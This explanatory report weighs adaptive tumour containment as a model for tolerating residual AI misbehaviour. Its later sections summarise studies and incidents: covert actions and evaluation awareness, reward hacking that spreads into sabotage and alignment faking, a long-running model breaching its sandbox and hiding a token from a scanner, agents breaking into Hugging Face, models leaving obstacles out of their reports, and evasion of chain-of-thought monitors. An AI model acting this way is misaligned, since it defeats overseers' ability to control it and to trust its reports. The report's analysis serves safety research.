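In the same model, containment has no purpose if continuous treatment would control the tumour indefinitely. The cancer eventually relapses on continuous treatment only if resistant cells divide faster than they die and also outgrow the sensitive cells that the drug is suppressing. If either condition fails, pausing treatment only leaves the patient with more cancer.

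Browning and colleagues estimated how often this happens from the PSA records of men whose PSA was rising after radiotherapy, and who took part in an older Canadian trial of intermittent ADT led by Nicholas Bruchovsky. Of the 109 men, 85 had enough measurements and the model could fit 73. For each man, the team generated many sets of parameter values consistent with his record. Relapse was inevitable in only about 43% of these sets, and only 12% progressed within the simulated period of 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Adaptive therapy delayed progression in about 95% of the sets that progressed.

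One man had a 0.7% probability of eventual relapse, another almost 100% and a third 35%. A single best estimate can mislead, since the best-fitting parameters for the third man predicted no relapse. Browning and colleagues conclude that most of their simulated patients would probably benefit from continuous treatment.

That conclusion should not be applied to metastatic disease, which nearly always progresses on ADT. The model also leaves out new mutations, and the team excluded 12 men whose PSA the model could not reproduce, both of which could make permanent control look more common than it is. Still, containment can beat continuous treatment only if continuous treatment is going to fail.

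### When sensitive cells are a danger

A surviving sensitive cell takes up room, but it can also produce resistant descendants. Whether an extra sensitive cell helps depends on which effect is greater. Browning and colleagues mention resistant descendants as a risk of keeping a large, drug-sensitive tumour, although their model does not include it.

Suppose that sensitive and resistant cells divide at the same rate λ, and that a fraction μ of sensitive divisions produces a resistant cell. Let R be the number of resistant cells and K the maximum number of cells in the tumour. One extra sensitive cell takes up room, which reduces the growth of the resistant population by about λR/K cells a day, but it also adds at most λμ new resistant cells a day. The extra cell therefore helps as long as R/K, the resistant cells' share of that maximum, is greater than μ.

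If resistant cells make up 1% of the maximum and one division in ten million produces another resistant cell, containment easily beats continuous treatment. If there are no resistant cells yet, sensitive cells have nothing to suppress and each one is a possible source of resistance, so the best strategy is to kill as many as possible as soon as possible.

The balance also changes if the drug itself makes cells tolerant. If 1 in 50 dividing cells becomes resistant during treatment, a resistant share of 1% is too small to justify keeping the sensitive cells alive. Wu and colleagues make it a condition of adaptive therapy that treatment does not push sensitive cells into a drug-tolerant state or, if it does, that the cells quickly become sensitive again during pauses.

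Containment also depends on sensitive and resistant cells competing within the same tumour. The equations treat a patient's cancer as one tumour, and PSA measures only the total across all of them. A man with metastatic prostate cancer usually has several tumours, and sensitive cells in his hip cannot take room from resistant cells in his spine. Browning and colleagues acknowledge that multiple tumours would change the dynamics. If one tumour is mostly resistant, sensitive cells that regrow elsewhere during a treatment pause do nothing to hold it back.

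### A lung cancer that did not respond to containment

Adaptive therapy failed clearly in a mouse experiment at Moffitt, reported in *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* (Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included Gatenby and Brown, had expected it to work.

Researchers implanted a human lung cancer line, H3122, under the skin of mice without a working immune system. This cancer depends on an abnormal protein called ALK, which the drug alectinib blocks. When the tumours reached 250 to 300 cubic millimetres, the researchers divided 15 mice into three groups of five. One group had no treatment, one had alectinib every weekday, and one had adaptive treatment, which stopped when the tumour had shrunk by at least 25% and resumed when it had regained half of the lost volume. The experiment ended for each mouse when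 its tumour reached 2,000 cubic millimetres.

| Group | Average survival |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 52 days |
| Adaptive alectinib | 127 days |
| Continuous alectinib | 221 days |

The reported p-value, below 0.002, comes from a test of all three groups together, including the untreated mice. Even so, the 94-day difference between the treated groups is hard to dismiss, and it favours continuous treatment.

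Pressley and colleagues looked for the reason in the growth of the untreated tumours. If crowding matters, growth should slow as a tumour gets larger. But in four of the five mice, a model with no growth limit fit the data better than one with a limit, after adjusting for the second model's extra parameter. The tumours grew by about 7.6% a day, doubling every nine days, and showed little sign of slowing before the experiment ended.

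The estimated limits were very uncertain, from 2.4 billion to 100 billion cells. At the researchers' conversion of a million cells per cubic millimetre, treatment began at 250 to 300 million cells, at most about 12% of even the lowest limit. The Moffitt prostate equations would also predict little suppression in a tumour that far below its limit. The experiment is therefore consistent with the theory, but it shows that a cancer can be large enough to kill before its cells compete strongly.

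The other explanation concerns how cells become resistant. In the models by Pressley and colleagues, every cell can raise or lower its resistance, rather than belonging to one of two fixed types, and higher resistance slows its growth. On the drug, a cell with too little resistance is at a severe disadvantage, so resistance rises quickly. Off the drug, a resistant cell grows only somewhat more slowly than a sensitive one, so resistance falls more slowly than it rose. Each cycle then leaves the tumour more resistant than before.

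The researchers simulated three adaptive rules on the mice that had received continuous treatment, and none did better than continuous treatment. They then made the simulated cells lose resistance faster during pauses, and adaptive therapy showed clear benefits once cells lost resistance at least five times as readily as they gained it. This part of the explanation is less certain because the models could not reproduce the rise and fall of tumour volume in the adaptive group. The experiment also used only one cell line.

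Cancers probably differ in this respect. In the earlier mouse experiments with ovarian cancer, sensitive cells recovered once the drug had worn off. Wu and colleagues cite the IMPROVE trial as evidence that breaks in first-line treatment can extend survival and reduce side effects in people with bowel cancer, particularly when the tumour is on the left side of the bowel. It is still unknown whether prostate cancer cells resistant to abiraterone regain their sensitivity, or how fast.

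### Noisy PSA

Dosing by PSA also requires PSA to follow tumour size closely. Browning and colleagues estimated from the Canadian records how far the two can differ. In one simulation based on a real patient's record, PSA stayed about 20% too low for several months although the tumour did not change. Testing more often would not correct such an error, because the next test is likely to be wrong in the same direction.

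They then simulated the Moffitt rule with monthly, noisy PSA tests. For the man whose relapse was almost certain, adaptive therapy still delayed progression longer than continuous treatment under every set of parameters they tried. The testing errors were about as likely to lengthen his time to progression as to shorten it.

Xie and colleagues got a much less reassuring result when they added random errors of up to about 20% to each PSA reading. Twenty percent is close to the smallest change between two tests that a laboratory can distinguish from normal variation. Average time to progression under the Moffitt rule fell from 29.6 to 16.5 months, compared with 15.8 months on continuous treatment. The share of patients whom the rule harmed rose from 28% to 44%.

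Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definition of progression. In Browning's simulations, a tumour that outgrows its limit during a pause has not progressed if the drug still works. Xie's simulations count that growth as progression, and a PSA reading that is too low can delay the restart of treatment by another month. PSA errors therefore matter most if growth during a pause is dangerous even when the drug still works.

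### Can a computer find a better schedule?

The Moffitt rule depends only on a man's latest PSA reading. Xie and colleagues looked for a better rule using reinforcement learning, in which a program makes decisions in a simulation and gradually adjusts them to raise its score. The program used the man's past PSA readings and treatment to decide each month whether to give abiraterone. Its score was the number of months, up to 65, before the tumour was 20% above its starting size. It had to begin with treatment and to treat whenever the measured PSA was at or above its starting level.

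The researchers trained several versions and tested them on 1,000 simulated patients. The table gives the average number of months to progression. For the last column, a second program chose the worst available combination of growth and competition parameters for the patient each month.

| Schedule | Exact PSA | PSA errors of up to about 20% | Worst-case parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
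| Moffitt rule | 29.6 | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| Learned with exact PSA | 50.4 | 33.0 | 17.5 |
| Learned with PSA errors | 45.9 | 44.5 | 18.8 |
| Learned with changing parameters | 48.8 | 38.7 | 23.3 |

The first learned schedule treated in 30% of months, compared with 29% under the Moffitt rule, but gave about twice as many courses, each shorter. The improvement therefore came from timing, which suggests that the Moffitt rule misses much of the possible benefit. Training the program on imperfect data also helped. It did a few months worse when PSA was exact, but kept nearly all of its benefit when PSA was inexact.

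These gains have been shown only in simulation. The simulated patients come from the fitted Moffitt model, and even in the harshest tests the competition coefficient stayed at about 2 or more. The simulations left out resistance that arises during treatment and separate tumours, so a program trained this way would have no basis for treating a tumour like the one in the lung cancer experiment. The last column shows how much the results depend on competition, since the Moffitt rule did slightly worse than continuous treatment when competition was persistently weak.

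### The price of keeping a larger tumour

A larger tumour may also be more likely to spread. Browning and colleagues added a simple model of spread in which only cells on the surface of the tumour can start a new metastasis. The risk then rises with the surface area, which is proportional to the two-thirds power of the volume. A tumour held at 75% of its original size would start new metastases at almost four times the rate of one that treatment had shrunk to 10%.

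Adaptive therapy always delayed progression in the man who was almost certain to relapse, but in this model it postponed his next metastasis in only about 27% of simulations. It also did worse than continuous treatment across the whole simulated group.

The size of this penalty depends on how often the tumour spreads, which nobody has measured. Browning and colleagues chose a rate at which a tumour of maximum size would spread once every 100 days on average, which made shrinking it quickly very valuable. If spread is much rarer, adaptive therapy could do better, because delaying resistance also delays the point at which the tumour outgrows its original size. The researchers call their results illustrative, and we can't tell from them whether men on adaptive therapy face more metastases. The results do show that time to progression is too narrow a measure of success.

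### The conditions in prostate cancer

Together, the theory and experiments give six conditions for containment to beat continuous treatment. The evidence that metastatic prostate cancer meets them is stronger for some conditions than for others.

| Condition | Reason | Evidence in metastatic prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Full-dose treatment cannot cure the cancer or control it permanently | Otherwise a pause gives up a better result | Strong for most men; less clear for those with exceptional responses to early combinations |
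| Resistant cells are present but rare | If there are none, sensitive cells have nothing to suppress; if they dominate, the drug has little left to control | AR-V7 appears in some untreated tumours, but nobody has counted resistant cells in the trial patients |
| Sensitive and resistant cells compete strongly, in the same tumour | Otherwise the surviving sensitive cells add to the tumour without slowing resistance | Indirect, from models fitted to PSA |
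| Few new resistant cells arise, and tolerant cells recover during pauses | Otherwise each cycle leaves the tumour more resistant | Largely unknown; the neuroendocrine change suggests that some cells do switch type |
| A cheap, frequent test follows the tumour | Doctors must stop and restart at the right time | PSA is better than most markers, but can miss growth that scans detect |
| The patient can live safely with the tumour | The benefit takes years to appear | Plausible in men with few symptoms; the risk of further spread is unmeasured |

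These conditions can conflict. Sensitive cells compete best in a large tumour, but large tumours are also the most likely to cause symptoms and spread. The early drug combinations that now lengthen men's lives probably leave too few sensitive cells for containment to work. The best candidates would be men with established, slow-growing disease and few symptoms, whose cancer still responds to a drug that cannot cure it. The Moffitt abiraterone trial enrolled men much like this, so adaptive therapy is likely to do less well in other patients than it did in the trial.

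## What misbehaviour remains in AI systems after training, and how do developers handle it?

Whether containment could guide AI developers depends on what their systems still do wrong after training and how the developers respond. Residual misbehaviour is unwanted conduct, such as deception or cheating on tasks, that a system still shows after its developer has trained against it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both test for it and still find it. In 2026, OpenAI suspended one model's use inside the company and cancelled the release of another because of such misbehaviour.

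### How developers train and correct a model

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a scam or a lie, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a person, a second language model or, for programming tasks, a set of tests that the code has to pass.

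No grader measures exactly what the developer wants. For instance, a model can pass the tests by tampering with them, and training will then reinforce the tampering. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Developers correct misbehaviour with the same methods. To make a model flatter less, they can add examples in which it politely disagrees with the user, or show it pairs of answers and reward the better one. This can take a lot of data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites about 300,000 such pairs for one openly published model and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for another. Each adjustment makes some behaviour more or less likely. Nobody can locate a fault such as lying in the model's weights and delete it, so developers judge a correction by how often the fault appears in later tests.

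### Less deception, and more awareness of being tested

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their method teaches a model written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. They tested the method with 26 evaluations that differed widely from the training material.

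OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of these tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. Both are roughly thirtyfold reductions, but the researchers found more misbehaviour when they probed further. They had designed the tests to provoke misconduct, so the rates do not predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

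The result is also less certain than it appears because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In their chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, the models often mentioned that someone seemed to be testing them, and they did so more after the training. They took fewer covert actions when they believed this than when they did not, so the researchers could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement.

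If o3 always behaved well when it recognised a test, and otherwise misbehaved as often as before, it would have had to recognise 97% of the tests to bring its rate of misbehaviour down from 13% to 0.4%. That share seems too high for test recognition to explain the whole fall, unless the model often recognised tests without mentioning it. If it recognised half of them and behaved well in all of those, its rate in the other half would be 0.8%, still far below 13%.

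Evaluation awareness has since become a bigger problem. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 41.1% of samples in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September 2026, reasoned at length. If Astra misbehaved only in the other 59%, its rate of misbehaviour in those samples would be 1.7 times the measured rate, and the gap would be wider if Astra was sometimes aware without saying so. Apollo concluded that, with awareness this high, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment or misalignment, according to the newsletter Transformer.

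### Permitting a fault to stop it spreading

Anthropic's researchers came closest to tolerating a fault in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a model that had only learned to predict text information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

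The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its trainers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted more independently.

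The team found three remedies, which were preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting". The last changed a single line of the model's training instructions so that cheating became acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns a general habit of acting badly when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission to cheat. Anthropic said it already used the technique in training Claude.

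Preventing the cheating also stopped the spread, so the study does not show that tolerating a fault is better than removing it. Anthropic recommended inoculation as a backstop for cheating that its other measures miss. Developers still have to deal with the cheating, because a model that cheats on nearly every programming task is of little use to a programmer.

The other misconduct may also have been partly hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of spreading misconduct, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model trained with an unusual line in its instructions might behave well without that line but badly when a user's request happens to resemble it. Ordinary tests would then show an improvement that does not hold everywhere.

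### The case for removal

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, provide the most optimistic evidence that developers can train faults out. They tested whether AI agents could correct the faults. For each of ten faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power seeking, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small, openly available model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

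The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that scored 0.6 before training and 0.7 afterwards closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers multiplied together the share of the gap closed on each test, then took the corresponding root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, so agents could not succeed by improving on one test alone.

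For all ten faults, the agents' best method improved the model's score on a test the agents never saw. The improvements also appeared in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the longer audits, which used an automated tool called Petri to put models into scenarios designed to bring out misconduct. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one. That comparison favoured the agents, because they could pick the best of about 150 attempts while the humans had one try.

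Large improvements in the tests can still leave some misbehaviour in place. On flattery, the full system closed only 23.3% of the gap in one run and 29.4% in another. The models were small and had only half an hour of training, so these figures don't set a limit on what a developer could achieve.

A second experiment came closer to real practice. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65% in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent chose its solution using the same audit that supplied the final score, which tends to inflate the winner's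 score. The released model was also still well short of 100%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also note that correcting one fault can make another worse, and that agents have nothing to optimise against if a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, adds that research done by AI agents could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends harm. Developers would then wrongly believe they had corrected a model. The case for removing a fault is therefore strongest when people already know how to measure it.

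Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. The researchers detected and excluded these attempts rather than retraining the agents, and none of the methods they reported came from a cheating attempt.

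### Pausing and restoring a long-running model

Monitoring can also allow developers to keep using a faulty model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff were using it under supervision when it began to do things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

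In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that was supposed to isolate it, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in later record attempts. In another case, the model disguised an access token so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and wrote openly that it was doing so.

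OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model further, partly to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that can interrupt a session. The monitor follows the whole session because a series of steps that each look harmless can lead to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one, for no good reason, the model explored other running systems and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited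 access anyway and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

Here OpenAI clearly decided to accept some remaining misbehaviour, but only under supervision and after more training. The evidence is thin because the replay covered few situations and the model might not attempt the same thing twice. The company also made the "low severity" judgement itself, and the second example was harmless partly by luck.

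In the same month, agents in one of OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task, which showed that OpenAI's safeguards elsewhere were weak. By 19 August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

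### Leaving bad reasoning unpunished

OpenAI deliberately tolerates one visible sign of misbehaviour, a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought. It avoids penalising this reasoning during reinforcement learning and tries to keep the chain of thought away from the automated graders. Penalising the reasoning can teach a model to hide its plans while it continues to cheat, and OpenAI wants its monitors to be able to read those plans.

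The practice has lapsed at times. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reproduces OpenAI's announcement that graders had seen some chains of thought during the training of models it later released. OpenAI corrected this and found no clear evidence that its models had become harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood Research, a separate organisation, mostly agrees with that analysis.

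A model's reasoning can become less informative even when graders never see it. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra was nevertheless more likely to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised task. Forkast adds that Astra's actions, viewed without its reasoning, had become easier to monitor. So developers may still catch an agent doing something wrong when they can no longer read why, but they would miss a fault that shows only in the reasoning.

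OpenAI still regards training as its main defence against misbehaviour and monitoring as a further layer. It monitors every external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and this takes considerable computing power. According to OpenAI's safety overview, such a model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally.

### Deciding how much is acceptable

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The company gave the same rating to Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5. A model with a low risk rating may still deceive people occasionally, if it cannot do much damage or if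 its developer would notice in time. The rating also depends on tests that evaluation awareness can distort.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

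Jain also described a trade-off that helps explain why OpenAI could not simply train harder against the fault. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing difficult tasks than earlier models, which tended to give up too soon, but that persistence also makes a model more likely to cross a limit. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company finds it hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

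OpenAI had meanwhile paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after OpenAI shelved its predecessor.

GPT-6.2 Astra still had some of the faults that had stopped the earlier release. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released it with broader monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment during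 internal training and evaluation. The company seems to have judged it against what it had already released and accepted some decline on individual measures. The blogger considers even the similar scores bad news, because tests become more misleading as models grow more capable and better at recognising them.

Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes a version of Astra that security researchers can use to look for software weaknesses. OpenAI trained this version to stay within the targets the researchers have authorised, and based its safety test for the launch partly on the Hugging Face break-in.

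## Is tumour containment a credible model for tolerating misbehaviour in AI systems?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra knowing that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Developers accept faults like this because no faultless model exists and a slightly faulty one is still useful. Containment would give them a different reason to tolerate a fault, because removing it completely might let a worse one spread. This reasoning applies to AI only if the features that make containment work in a tumour have counterparts in an AI system.

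### Earlier comparisons with cancer, bacteria and pests

Several authors have drawn lessons for AI from diseases and pests, mostly about resistance. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) considers AI agents that can copy themselves and pass on changes to their copies. He argues that a safeguard can reduce the number of agents while changing which ones survive and reproduce, just as chemotherapy can shrink a tumour while tolerant cells survive and cause a relapse.

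The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar argument about future systems that evolve by themselves. They compare these systems to bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and pests that became immune to pesticides (TechRadar, *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*). The blog The NESS (2026) goes further and predicts that any control on such systems will become a selective pressure that they find ways around.

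In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026) draws a lesson from antibiotics that counts against tolerance. Doses too low to stop ordinary bacteria favour the resistant ones. In the same way, an agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards can learn to get around them, and the know-how can spread to other agents in files, prompts or code. Chassang wants developers to detect serious misalignment early and contain it by a standard procedure.

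There seems to be no published proposal to use adaptive therapy as a model for AI. The comparison below is this report's own, although most of the arguments on each side come from other authors.

### The case for restraint

The case for containment starts from the claim that nobody can remove all misbehaviour. According to *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a universally aligned and trustworthy AI agent is no more realistic than a universally aligned and trustworthy human, because the abilities that make an agent generally intelligent also let it behave badly. Some cancer researchers take a similar view of cancer. In *Harvard talk envisions path to containing cancer* (Harvard Gazette, 2018), the speaker, Aktipis, suggests that research could accept cancer as genetically inevitable.

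If some misbehaviour will always remain, it matters which kind. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that training may penalise narrow misaligned goals while broader ones keep earning high rewards. For example, a model might learn both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, it is likely to find dishonest ways of making money that its own standard allows. *Deep Deceptiveness* adds that training against every hint of deception can leave general problem-solving skills that together produce deception, although none of them looks deceptive alone.

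Containment makes sense only if removing open cheating causes the number of hidden cases to rise, as the number of resistant cells does in competitive release. A rise in the hidden share alone is not enough. Suppose that a model cheats 1,000 times in a large batch of tasks, 950 times openly and 50 times in ways its developer can rarely detect. Further training removes 90% of the open cheating and 10% of the hidden cheating, which leaves 95 open cases and 45 hidden ones. The hidden share has risen from 5% to 32%, but there is less cheating of both kinds, so the developer has no reason to hold back on training.

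Reinforcement learning could produce such a rise. A model usually takes one approach on each attempt, and training reinforces whatever scores well. As long as open cheating scores well, nothing in the training favours a hidden method. If the developer penalises open cheating but honest work still scores badly, hidden cheating may replace it. If 500 of the 855 open cases that training removed became hidden ones, there would be 545 hidden cases instead of 45. The total would still fall from 1,000 to 640, but about 85% of the remaining cases would be hidden, and the developer would rarely detect them. Restraint would mean leaving some of the open cheating alone because it is visible and can still be corrected.

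Training can reduce one fault and worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a method that trains a model to agree with itself, using models that researchers had deliberately given particular faults. The method reduced reward hacking in some models and increased flattery in others. Because these were different models, the drop in reward hacking did not cause the rise in flattery.

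### Two practices that resemble containment

Inoculation prompting resembles containment in that Anthropic's researchers permitted cheating and saw less of the model's other misconduct. But that misconduct came from learning to cheat, so the cheating was not suppressing it through competition, as sensitive cells suppress resistant ones in adaptive therapy. If a tumour's sensitive cells were producing resistant ones this quickly, the doctor should kill the sensitive cells as early as possible.

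OpenAI's practice of keeping graders away from the chain of thought is a closer match for tumour containment, because restraint keeps the problem visible. Penalising written plans to cheat could remove the evidence without stopping the cheating, much as abiraterone can lower PSA further than it shrinks the tumour. But OpenAI leaves the plans unpenalised so that it can act against the cheating, whereas adaptive therapy leaves drug-sensitive cancer cells alive to suppress resistant ones.

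Another of Chassang's lessons from medicine fits this practice better. The World Health Organization classes some antibiotics as reserve drugs, because limiting bacteria's exposure to them keeps them effective. He suggests that AI developers keep a capability gap between widely deployed agents and the models that monitor them, so that the agents do not adapt to the monitors. Leaving a chain of thought ungraded similarly keeps it in reserve for monitoring.

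### What corresponds to what

It is tempting to equate sensitive cells with good behaviour and resistant cells with bad. But sensitive cells are cancer too, and doctors would remove them if they could do so without helping the resistant ones. The nearest counterparts are these:

| Tumour | AI system | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive cells | Misbehaviour that training or monitoring catches | A tendency within one model, not a separate living thing |
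| Resistant cells | Misbehaviour that escapes both | The same |
| Healthy tissue | Good conduct | Training can turn bad conduct into good; abiraterone cannot turn a cancer cell into a healthy one |
| Drug | Corrective training, filters, restrictions | Training changes the system itself |
| Pause in treatment | A stop in corrective training | The model's weights stay as they are |
| Space and nutrients | Reward during training, or computing power | Developers control most of the supply |
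| PSA | Test scores and monitoring alerts | The system may recognise a test |
| Patient | Everyone the system affects | Most of them did not agree to the risk |

### Is there a population?

A tumour contains billions of cells that differ from one another and pass their differences on. A deployed language model is one set of weights, and its developer may run thousands of identical copies. If the model cheats on 2% of tasks, every copy would cheat in the circumstances that bring the behaviour out. Shutting down the copies that were caught therefore leaves the rate at 2%, whereas killing resistant cells leaves fewer of them. Identical copies also include no variants that could hold one another back, as cells in a tumour can.

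Successive versions of a model differ, but the developer decides which ones to copy. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. It contrasts breeding, in which people choose which systems reproduce, with an open ecosystem, in which nobody does. Developers today are mostly breeders, and they can withdraw an entire version, which farmers could never do with the diamondback moth.

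The best reply is that many agents now run at once, and copies with the same weights can diverge through their notes and messages. Chassang finds evidence of this in reports on the Hugging Face attack. The agents shared discoveries and stolen credentials on a message board. A newly arrived agent accepted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how their task was scored, then began organising hundreds of others. Another agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but carried on because its peers were doing it, and another called it unethical and refused. The reports do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves, so Chassang argues that ideas spread instead.

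This makes the AI system look more like a population, but not one that favours containment. In the Moffitt equations, a resistant cell cannot make a sensitive neighbour resistant. Bacteria can do this by passing on small rings of DNA that carry resistance, and Chassang compares the spread of ideas among agents to this process. Leaving more susceptible agents running could therefore help the misconduct spread, because each of them could pick it up from others.

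Agents that copied themselves would form a true population. Cadotte calls such populations a foreseeable engineering problem, though he thinks it uncertain when they will evolve without human direction. He models authorised agents, H, which occasionally produce unauthorised ones, U:

H(t+1) = a·H(t)

U(t+1) = b·U(t) + c·H(t)

Suppose there are 1,000 authorised agents and no unauthorised ones at the start. The authorised population grows by a factor of a = 1.1 each generation, and each authorised agent produces an average of c = 0.001 unauthorised agents per generation. Each unauthorised agent leaves an average of b = 0.5 successors, so every unauthorised lineage eventually dies out. Yet after t = 50 generations there are about 117,000 authorised agents and 196 unauthorised ones, and both numbers are still growing by 10% a generation. The unauthorised population keeps growing because authorised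 agents keep adding to it, much as sensitive cells can produce resistant descendants. Removing unauthorised agents faster would lower their number, but stopping the increase would require authorised agents to produce fewer of them or to multiply more slowly.

Cadotte also shows that switching between two controls can fail even if each works when applied continuously. Suppose agents come in two types. Under rule A, each type 1 agent leaves two type 2 successors, and type 2 agents leave none. Rule B does the reverse. Under either rule alone, the population dies out within two generations. If the rules alternate, starting with rule A and one type 1 agent, the population doubles every generation. The parallel with adaptive therapy is loose because the therapy alternates a drug with no drug, but a developer who planned to pause and restart controls on such agents would have to test the whole schedule.

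### Does one kind of conduct hold back another?

Chassang's own model is the closest thing in AI research to control by competition. Simulated farming agents must trade with each other to make beer. They then decide how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in more farms. Generous agents expand more slowly, so selfish ones replace them unless the generous refuse to trade with the selfish.

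Suppose a share u of the agents is selfish. The others, the enforcers, trade only among themselves and give away a share s of their beer. A selfish agent's growth is proportional to u, and an enforcer's to (1 − s)(1 − u). If enforcers give away half their beer, they grow faster than selfish agents only while fewer than a third of the agents are selfish. The enforcers can therefore suppress a small selfish minority, but will lose if chance events push it above that threshold.

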